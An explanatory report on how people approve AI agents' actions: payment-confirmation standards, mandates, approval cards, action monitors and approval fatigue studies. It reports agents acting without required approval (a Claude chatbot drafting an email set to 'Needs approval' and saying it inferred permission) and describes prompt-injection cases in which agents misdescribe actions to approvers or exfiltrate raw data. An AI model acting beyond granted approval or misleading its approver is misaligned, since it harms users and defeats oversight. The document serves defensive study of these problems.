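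The design also differs from a passkey login in other ways. The signed record has the type "payment.get", so a bank that checks the type can't mistake a login signature for an approval to pay. The design always requires user verification. The shop can use the bank's passkey, which the normal domain rule would forbid, but only if the bank allowed this when the customer created the passkey. Many passkeys now sync between devices, so the browser can add a second signature from a key that never leaves one device. This gives the bank evidence that the customer was using a device it knows.

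For software testing, a tester can switch on a mode in an automated browser that acts as if the user had seen the payment details and accepted them. W3C tells browser makers to check first that the browser is in an automation context. But agents often run in automated browsers, and none of the payment fields that the browser signs shows whether this mode was on, so a bank would presumably have to rely on the agent's provider to keep it off. The passkey check would still follow, but a person could complete it without having seen the payment details.

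Secure Payment Confirmation first became a Candidate Recommendation in June 2023, and the version of July 2026 is still a draft. To advance, it needs two independent browser implementations that work with each other. The latest version of the passkey standard, Level 3, became a full Recommendation in August 2026, as two earlier versions had.

### Payments when nobody is there

All of this requires the customer to be available at the time of payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, also covers payments made when she isn't.

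In its human-present mode, the agent prepares a purchase and the user signs the final version. The traveller would sign for one seat on one Friday flight at €84.00. This is an action-bound approval, much like the one in the worked example.

In its human-not-present mode, the user signs a mandate in advance. This statement limits what an agent may do, where, and until when. The traveller might sign "move me to any Friday flight for up to €100, if a seat becomes free before Thursday noon". If a seat becomes free overnight, the agent can buy it while she sleeps, and the airline can check the purchase against her limits.

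If the user signs a mandate before the agent chooses a flight, her signature proves that she approved the limits, but not the flight itself. If a prompt injection made the agent pick a €99 seat with a seven-hour layover, the purchase would still fall within the mandate and have a valid signature behind it.

| Scheme | What the person approves | What breaks the approval | Must she be there when the payment happens? |
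|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rules | The amount and the payee | A change to either | Yes, unless the bank applies an exemption |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The payee, amount and card in the browser's dialog | A change to any of them | Yes |
| AP2, human present | The final purchase | A change to the purchase | Yes |
| AP2, human not present | Limits on a future purchase | A purchase outside the limits | No |

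On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for AI agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework contributed by Mastercard. One working group covers how agents sign in and how people delegate to them. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*. A second group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments.

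FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists the problems the groups hope to solve. Services have no consistent way to verify what a user wanted or which agent is acting, and users may have to hand over their credentials. The sign-in group also plans to clearly separate actions a user starts from those an agent starts. A website that receives only a password and some clicks can't reliably tell them apart.

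The work was still at an early stage in the autumn. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published on 18 September, FIDO's chief executive Andrew Shikiar described open standards as something the industry had yet to establish. EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, released a draft framework on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of the month. The draft focuses on card payments where the customer's intent has to be managed over time, which is also the harder half of AP2.

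### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, proposes the most complete combination of these ideas, for coding agents and other agents that call services directly. A passkey needs a human gesture every time, so an agent can't use one on its own. The design therefore gives the agent's software its own keys and requires a human gesture only to set limits at the start and to approve the few actions that matter most.

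The agent holds no keys and is treated as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware, with a separate key for each pair of agent and service. The software that runs the agent identifies the site from the live connection, a job the browser would normally do. An injected instruction can make the model request a signature, but the model can't control which site the signature is for.

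Before the agent can use its key, a person signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. It also sets a minimum level of protection for the key, on a scale from software storage up to hardware that isolates both the key and the agent's code. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent's mandate cannot permit anything the first does not.

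Every signature then carries two flags in place of presence and verification:

- `mb` means that the agent is acting within its mandate. The authenticator sets this flag after comparing the request with the mandate. Nobody has to be present.
- `ha` means that a human approved this specific action. When the authenticator sets it, it must also attach the person's own passkey signature over a hash of the request.

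The attached signature is better than a plain flag because the service can check it instead of trusting the authenticator's report. The hash covers the action, a counter and a fresh challenge from the service, so each approval works only once.

The approval can take place on a second device. Suppose the traveller's agent runs in the cloud and the airline supports the design. Her mandate lets the agent view and change one booking and pay up to €100, with fresh approval for any payment. The agent looks up the booking and selects a Friday flight without fresh approval. When it tries to pay, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone, and she approves the payment there with her passkey. If an injected instruction causes the agent to try to change her contact address, the authenticator won't sign, because the mandate doesn't include that action.

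The design signs both mandates and approvals by putting a hash into the passkey's challenge, a shortcut that W3C's payment draft advises against. Ganesan has a good reason for using it, since existing passkeys can do this without modification. But it brings back the display problem, because an ordinary passkey prompt won't describe a mandate. Other software has to present the mandate in plain language, and the person has to trust that its description matches what she is signing.

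Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. The paper gives an informal security analysis and no measurements of speed or usability. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware on the same machine might be able to pose as the agent, although it couldn't forge a human approval. The design also assumes that each request passes through the authenticator. This suits an API, but a website that issues a session cookie after login and then accepts any click would benefit little.

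### Fingerprint hardware for agents

Businesses can already buy a simpler version of the approval step. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reported on 20 October that the security company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. SecurityBrief describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent and classifies it as allow, gate or deny. A gated request waits until an authorised person approves it with a live fingerprint on a Token device, and the approval is tied to that person and that transaction. Token claims no high-consequence action can go ahead unless the correct human approves it.

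These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the last one depends on more than the fingerprint sensor. An action doesn't trigger a fingerprint check if the gateway wrongly classifies it as harmless or if it bypasses the gateway. The approver also needs to see the transaction on a screen the agent can't alter. Otherwise, even a perfect fingerprint match shows only that the right employee approved something, which may not have been what she thought it was.

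### How often the check happens

The flight change involves two logins, one payment and about twenty-five clicks. How much of this the traveller approves depends mostly on when the approval prompts appear.

| When the software asks | Checks | What she approves | What happens without a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per session | 1 | The use of both logins | The payment and 25 clicks |
| At each login | 2 | The email login, then the airline login | The payment and 25 clicks |
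| At each login and payment | 3 | Also €84.00 to the airline | 25 clicks |
| At each login, payment and major change | 4 | Also the move to the Friday flight | 24 clicks |
| At every action | 28 | Everything, one step at a time | Nothing |
| Mandate at the start, then each payment | 2 | The limits, then €84.00 to the airline | Only actions within the limits |

1Password falls in the first or second row, depending on whether the traveller approves both logins together. A European bank would probably add its own payment check, for a total of two or three checks. Token's gateway fits the fourth row if it works as described. In later tasks, Chrome can require fewer checks than the first row on sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in.

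Asking for a check at every action is the only approach that covers every action, but hardly anyone would tolerate it. At ten seconds each, 28 checks take almost five minutes, perhaps half as long as the whole task, and people stop reading the prompts long before the last one. The mandate looks like the best trade-off in the table because it needs only two checks and sets firm limits on everything else, but it is also the only approach there that requires the airline's cooperation.

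People are most likely to misunderstand the first two rows, because approving a login naturally feels like approving the job. Suppose the traveller approves the airline login at 14:02. By 14:12 the agent may have moved her to the Friday flight as she asked, cancelled her ticket without a refund, or moved the flight and also replaced her email address with a stranger's. In all three cases the fingerprint and the website would be genuine, and 1Password's record of the approval would show the same thing, that this login was released to this session.

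A stronger check at the login wouldn't change this, because even a passkey login produces an ordinary session cookie. The password manager doesn't handle requests for a cancellation or a new contact address, so it can't require a separate approval for them. That approval has to be required by the airline's server or by software that can stop the agent's actions before they reach the server.

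## What an approval prompt has to show

Even a genuine fingerprint gives no protection if the approval prompt describes the action falsely. On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion this way, the largest theft of its kind at the time. At least three people had to approve the transfer, and they did. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers had altered what the signers saw, so the signers approved the transfer without knowing what it would do.

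Cryptographers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the content a person reads must be the content the signature covers. Agents make this harder because a prompt written from page text or from the model's own summary can mislead the person, and an action-bound signature can't correct that.

In European payment law, the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* ties each approval to an amount and a payee, and requires payment providers to protect the information the payer sees at every stage of the process. But the chapter covers only payments, so it doesn't help when an agent asks to send an email or cancel a ticket.

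### Reading the action from the page

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, apply the same principle to agents that work in a browser. In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but the form behind it sends 5,000 to a stranger. A prompt that copies the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft, and she would probably agree. The Verifiable Action Card tries to prevent this in five parts:

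1. The software marks where text came from. The user's typed instruction counts as trusted. Everything from the page, including the names of its buttons, counts as untrusted. This may discourage the model from following an injection, but the design doesn't depend on it.
2. Before an action that may be hard to reverse, ordinary code reads the action from the page's structure. It finds the form that the button belongs to and notes where the form sends its data, who the recipient is, how much money is involved and whether there is a file attached. In the example, it finds the transfer, the stranger's address and the 5,000.
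3. The browser puts these details on a trusted display, which is a part of the screen or a separate device that neither the web page nor the agent can alter. Here it is the browser's own interface, outside the page. The page can't restyle the card or push details out of view, and the default answer is to refuse.
4. Risk rules decide which actions need a card and which cards need a warning. They look at what a button does and ignore its label. A warning appears if the user's instruction doesn't mention the outside recipient or the amount, or if she asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. Other actions need a single tap.
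5. When the browser sends the request, the software compares the recipient and amount with the ones that the user approved. If either has changed, it stops the action and shows the card again.

The card would work less well for the traveller. She asked her agent to pay the difference in fare and never mentioned €84.00, so the fourth part would label the amount as coming from the page and warn her about a legitimate payment. The card also has no field for a travel date. If the agent had picked a Saturday flight at the same price, the website, payee and amount would all look right. Someone would have to add the details that matter for each kind of action, which is a lot of work on the open web.

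The risk rules look mainly for forms and submit buttons, but many modern websites send data through scripts, and the published rules may not catch every such action. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also leak information just by opening a web address, which the card doesn't cover.

Even an accurate prompt can't help users if it doesn't appear. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent gave them no way to approve or refuse its actions in the remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

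### A simulated person made every decision

Irshad and colleagues tested their card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 of them legitimate tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the web server received the harmful submission, regardless of what the agent reported.

| What stood between the agent and the action | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% |
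| A prompt based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| The Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| The card without the marking of text | 0% | 77% |

The ordinary prompt was almost useless, while the card stopped every attack and barely reduced task completion. The last row suggests that marking text added little in these tests.

Without an approval prompt, the attack rate ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for a model with only seven trials. The abstract gives this range, but one passage in the paper gives it as 80 to 100%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b ran the full set of scenarios. Newer models would probably resist more of the attacks that rely on injected instructions. That may not help against a form with a hidden recipient, because the agent does exactly what the user asked and may not be able to see the hidden field.

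The 0% in the table comes from an experiment that used a fixed rule in place of human users. With the card, the rule refused every action that carried a warning, so a program that automatically blocked those actions would have had the same result. The experiment is a good test of the risk rules, but it doesn't measure how people would respond to the card.

Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the card's truthfulness, because they consider the simulated person the same in both conditions. This seems too strong. With the ordinary prompt, the simulated person refused only if the text contained one of a few alarming words, such as "delete" or "transfer", that the user hadn't used. With the card, it could also use the verdict of the risk rules. A careful person might do better than the simulated one did with the ordinary prompt, and a hurried person would do worse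 than it did with the card.

The legitimate tasks were also easy for the card to handle. They used either an ordinary form on the site itself or a recipient and amount that the user had named, so the rules were unlikely to trigger a warning, and Irshad and colleagues recorded no wrongful refusals. The traveller's €84.00 would have triggered a warning, and the simulated person would have refused to pay it.

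The fifth part has been tested the least. The card stopped an attack that changed the recipient after approval, but Irshad and colleagues leave systematic testing of pages that change this way to future work.

### The agent's explanation beside the facts

An approval card can contain all the true details and still mislead if the agent's own account appears next to them. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) measured the size of this effect. They built a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway generates the card from the actual request, and the user's phone signs that request with a passkey.

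The gateway rejects any request that contains fields the tool doesn't accept, so nothing can travel in a field that the approval card doesn't show. It also replaces shortcuts to files with the files' real locations. If a request contains thousands of blank characters, the card collapses them into a short note so that they don't push the important part off the screen.

Kodathala and colleagues then used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting something else. Against a simulated approver that compared the details with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time with the card. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. The card made no difference for this approver,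 and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5%.

1Password's prompt for Claude has the same mixture, because it can show the model's reason beside the name of the login. Kodathala and colleagues label the model's explanation as untrusted and hide it until the user opens it. Removing it would be safest for a trusting user, but she would have less help with a legitimate request she didn't expect.

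A prompt can also show too little of the request. When Kodathala and colleagues limited their card to the payee and the amount, the two details a bank has to show, 20% of attacks got past a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks things, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter card did not show an extra recipient on an email, for example.

These approvers were also simulations, but Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to make similar decisions. Some products already use language models as reviewers. In one case, a user wanted to email a report to her boss, and the agent added a second recipient that its description didn't mention. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They did about equally well whether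 or not the card included the agent's explanation, unlike the trusting simulated approver.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials contained placeholder text where a real report should have been, and the models objected when they saw it on the card. Without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%, but the problem could easily occur in real products, because a more detailed prompt gives the approver more to misunderstand.

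Showing the card on a separate phone instead of the agent's own computer made almost no difference. This is encouraging for 1Password, whose prompt appears on the same Mac as the agent. But the tests never attacked the computer's display, and a second device should help against that kind of attack.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks. The proof that nothing happens without the user's real approval assumes that the user decides from the trusted details, that only she can register the first passkey, and that the page displaying the card is honest. Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers dropped one of these assumptions. Without the first, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker. If the user approves, her signature on the larger payment is valid.

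### When the effect isn't known in advance

An accurate approval prompt can also go out of date before the agent acts. Suppose a user approves an email to "the sales team", and somebody adds an outside contractor to that list before the agent sends it. The request hasn't changed, but the contractor now gets the email too. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, calls this "stale consent". In its tests on 1,377 actions that real agents proposed in controlled settings, approving the tool, the session or the wording of the request allowed an unsafe, wider effect for 7.8% of the actions.

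The proposed remedy, a program called EffectGuard, does a trial run to find out what the action would change, asks the user to approve that result, and checks again just before acting that the effect hasn't grown. In the tests it allowed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless actions. A simpler method, which blocks the action if anything has changed since the approval, was equally safe but blocked some harmless actions. The final check in the Verifiable Action Card is narrower than EffectGuard's, since it would detect a new address in the recipient field but not a new name on an existing list.

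Existing software often lacks this check. Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent frameworks handle approvals. In four of the eight they could test for this, the action could change after it was approved but before it ran.

A trial run may not be practical for a terminal command, which can start a program that does almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. The paper gives the example of a prompt asking for approval to build a program. The command looks routine, but one of the program's components contains a malicious script that reads the user's private SSH key. The prompt shows the command accurately but doesn't show that running it will let the script read the key.

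YoloFS is a file system that moves most of the user's review to the end. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes apart from the user's real files. When the agent has finished, the user sees which files it changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can't make this decision itself. The user can't undo the agent reading a secret, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

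Zhong and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them, and in the other three the user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions.

This approach is attractive because the user judges the result itself instead of a prediction. It works poorly for the actions the traveller cares about. An unsent email draft is close to a result the user can check, but a payment or ticket cancellation usually takes effect at once.

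### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Some actions are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier, and a prompt that shows only the action can't reveal this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the raw rows of the invoices instead of the totals. It then requests permission to send the auditor this file.

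The user has approved this recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is ordinary. A truthful approval card would show all of that. But this step, though acceptable by itself, completes something the user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure.

Their answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which combines an approval screen with a monitor. The monitor records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file *z* using the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the file inherits the ancestry of every input:

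L(*z*) ⊇ L(*x*₁) ∪ L(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₖ)

Here L(*z*) is the set of all sources that the file may contain material from. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps a source in the set even if the agent read it but copied nothing. In the example, the set for `report.csv` includes the raw invoice rows, and so would the set for any copy of it under a more harmless-sounding name.

Before the agent sends anything, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, then compares it with the user's original instruction. There are three possible verdicts:

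- Unknown means that the record is too incomplete to judge.
- Violation means that the record is complete and the effect would break the instruction.
- Allowed means that the record is complete and the monitor found no conflict.

Many security tools would have to treat missing evidence as either safe or dangerous. The separate verdict for missing evidence lets the designer decide how to handle it, such as by blocking the action or asking a person.

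The monitor has to consider how the agent made a file as well as what went into it, because a proper file of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows.

The approval screen quotes the user's instruction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, a short statement describes the action and what led to it. In the invoice example, it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the recorded events behind the statement to check it, and she may well need to, because a hurried reader could think it describes a legitimate file of totals. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the user has to judge the action herself.

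### How often the monitor is right

Hossain and colleagues first tested the monitor without human participants. They gave it 120 situations in which an agent was about to break the user's instruction. It detected 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In 120 harmless situations, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

The monitor detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the action itself, but only 69 of 80 (86%) that built up over several steps. Detection of these cumulative violations fell to 60% when the monitor lacked the links between files, and to 20% when it had no memory of earlier steps.

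The monitor can also automatically block every violation and every "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open-weight models, each in 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| | Harmful actions carried out, no gate | Harmful actions carried out, with gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
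| Qwen3 8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

These are strong results for a check that takes a few hundredths of a second, but they depend on the monitor having a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, detection of cumulative violations fell to 64%, and blocking every "unknown" meant only 77% of harmless tasks finished. The record may also be incomplete when an agent uses ordinary websites, because much of what a site does with the user's data happens on its own servers.

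### What 80 people approved

Hossain and colleagues also tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each screen. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
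| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so the difference between those two rows shows the effect of organising them. After adjustment for factors such as task length, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be better than the log, but it could also make no difference or be slightly worse. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

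People need accurate evidence to make these decisions, and they did badly with the plain prompt, which didn't provide it. Yet even with the best screen in the study, which showed the instruction, the exact action and a correct statement of its consequences, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The automatic gate let through only 6 of the 58 harmful actions that Llama proposed, or about 10%. The test cases were different, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it supports the researchers' suggestion that software should block clear violations and leave the "unknown" cases to people.

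The ledger was particularly disappointing for violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short to explain how information passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Better evidence also takes longer to read. People took about twice as long to decide with the ledger as with the plain prompt, though about five seconds less than with the log. At 33 seconds each, the traveller's four checks for her logins, payment and change of flight would take a little over two minutes. People using the ledger also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 for the plain prompt, so some of the extra safety may come from being more suspicious of all requests.

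Every statement on the ledger's screen was correct in this study. In real use, the monitor would sometimes miss a violation, and a person who had learned to trust it might then look less closely than someone with a plain log. Hossain and colleagues want to test this next by showing people deliberately wrong summaries. They also point out that half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to read every one. The traveller might see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

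## What happens when people are asked again and again

People who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, have little reason to read each new one closely, so their attention declines. This is called approval fatigue. Agents make it worse because they request approval so often. According to Anthropic, developers using its coding agent, Claude Code, must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, often in the middle of other work.

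### Phones and browsers before agents

Researchers measured similar problems long before agents existed. In 2012, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed an app to do. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

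Browser warnings did better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected data on more than 25 million security warnings shown to real Chrome and Firefox users. People continued past Chrome's warning that it couldn't verify a site's identity 70.2% of the time. For the other five kinds of warning they studied, the figure ranged from about 7% to 33%, so a well-designed warning can evidently stop most people.

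How often a warning appeared also seemed to matter. Chrome's identity warning had three common causes. People continued past the most frequent one 81.8% of the time, and about half of those who continued did so within 1.7 seconds. For the least frequent, an expired certificate, 57.4% continued, and half of them did so within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, although the causes also differed in other ways. For example, an expired certificate may be more surprising because the site worked last week.

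Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after only three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, since nobody needs to read the same text three times. But Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* that brain imaging also shows a weaker response to repeated warnings.

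*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review that also covers notices that ask people to consent to data collection, reports that the decline in attention is noticeable from the second showing. It finds that attention recovers after a period without warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. However, people who get used to dismissing warnings in one place may dismiss similar ones elsewhere.

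### Requests that keep coming until someone accepts

Attackers can exploit people's impatience with repeated requests. In September 2022 someone broke into the ride-hailing company Uber through a contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says that the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password, which malware had stolen from a personal device. Each login also needed the contractor's approval, so the contractor received a request every time the attacker tried to log in. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and some of Uber's internal tools.

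The security news site Dark Reading reports that the attacker also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, pretended to be from technical support, and told them to accept the request.

A common defense against this attack is number matching. The login page displays a short number, and the person has to enter it in the app on their phone. The number would have been on the attacker's screen, so the contractor couldn't have accepted a request just to stop the interruptions. The WhatsApp message might still have worked, since the attacker could have sent the number too.

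Number matching is less useful when an agent makes the request. It shows that the person approving a login can see the screen where it began, which helps when a stranger started it. When the traveller's own agent asks for the wrong account, the request comes from software she is using, so the correct number would be in front of her and she could copy it without reading anything else.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

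In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review an agent's requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

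The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer described in the next section. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

People also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

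Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other combinations follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both checks and let either one stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding a person would have prevented six more dangerous actions, but someone would have had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions.

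People also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which makes a person a weak backup for this classifier.

Adding a person could even make things worse if that person can cancel the classifier's refusals as well as add their own. If people could overrule the classifier, and approved the same commands as the testers did, only the 137 commands (13% of the total) that both the classifier and the testers had rejected would have stayed blocked. In practice, a person who knows that the classifier has just blocked a command would probably look at it more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

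### How far to trust the result

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Akhawe and Felt found the same weakness in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past a warning. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Claude Code's users may therefore be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a practice environment. The testers were also there to finish a coding task, which gave them a reason to keep going. But they knew someone was watching, which might have made them more careful than usual.

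Anthropic's published results also omit how many different dangerous commands it used and how often either side refused harmless ones. If it used only a few dangerous commands, the classifier judged the same ones many times, and its 937 successes are less impressive than they look. Refusals of harmless commands matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured these false alarms, but not in this experiment.

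Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security on a personal blog, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

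None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the comparison, because real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers at spotting dangerous commands to match the classifier. The exact figure of 13.6% is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every kind of approval prompt.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, according to the same announcement. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most requests are probably safe to approve.

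Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. The first reads every request and refuses both dangerous ones, along with 28 harmless ones because she would prefer to do the job differently. The second refuses 30 requests more or less at random and happens to approve both dangerous ones.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
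| Harmless requests refused | 28 of 998 | 30 of 998 |
| Requests approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Two people can have the same approval rate even if one stopped every attack and the other stopped none. When only two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, refusing both of them instead of neither changes the approval rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous and count how many of those requests were refused, as Anthropic's experiment did.

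Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that the same people will read and disagree when a question is worth their time. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, before the work begins, while a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one command. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans are dangerous or whether people would notice a dangerous one.

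Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher because few people like to admit this. One interviewee complained that frequent requests defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

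In the survey, 76.6% of developers also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to save attention, but it would fail when a harmful request looks both routine and expected, which is what an attacker would aim for.

### When danger is common

People perform much better in studies where many of the requests are harmful.

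| Study | Harmful requests | Harmful requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, four approval screens | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan, everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters, a browser game | About 34% | About two-thirds |
| Anthropic, a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |

The second row is from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) and covers the people who had to approve each action in a simulated day. The third is from *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), which analyses 409,000 decisions from a game about supervising a coding agent. Players approved or refused commands under time pressure, knowing that some would be attacks.

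The studies differ too much for the table to prove that rare danger caused the low score in the last row. Yan's participants judged purchases and messages, which are easier to understand than terminal commands, and Wauters's players were trying to win. Still, approval fatigue would produce this pattern. Wauters warns that threats are much rarer in everyday work than in the game, so people were probably at their most alert in the game.

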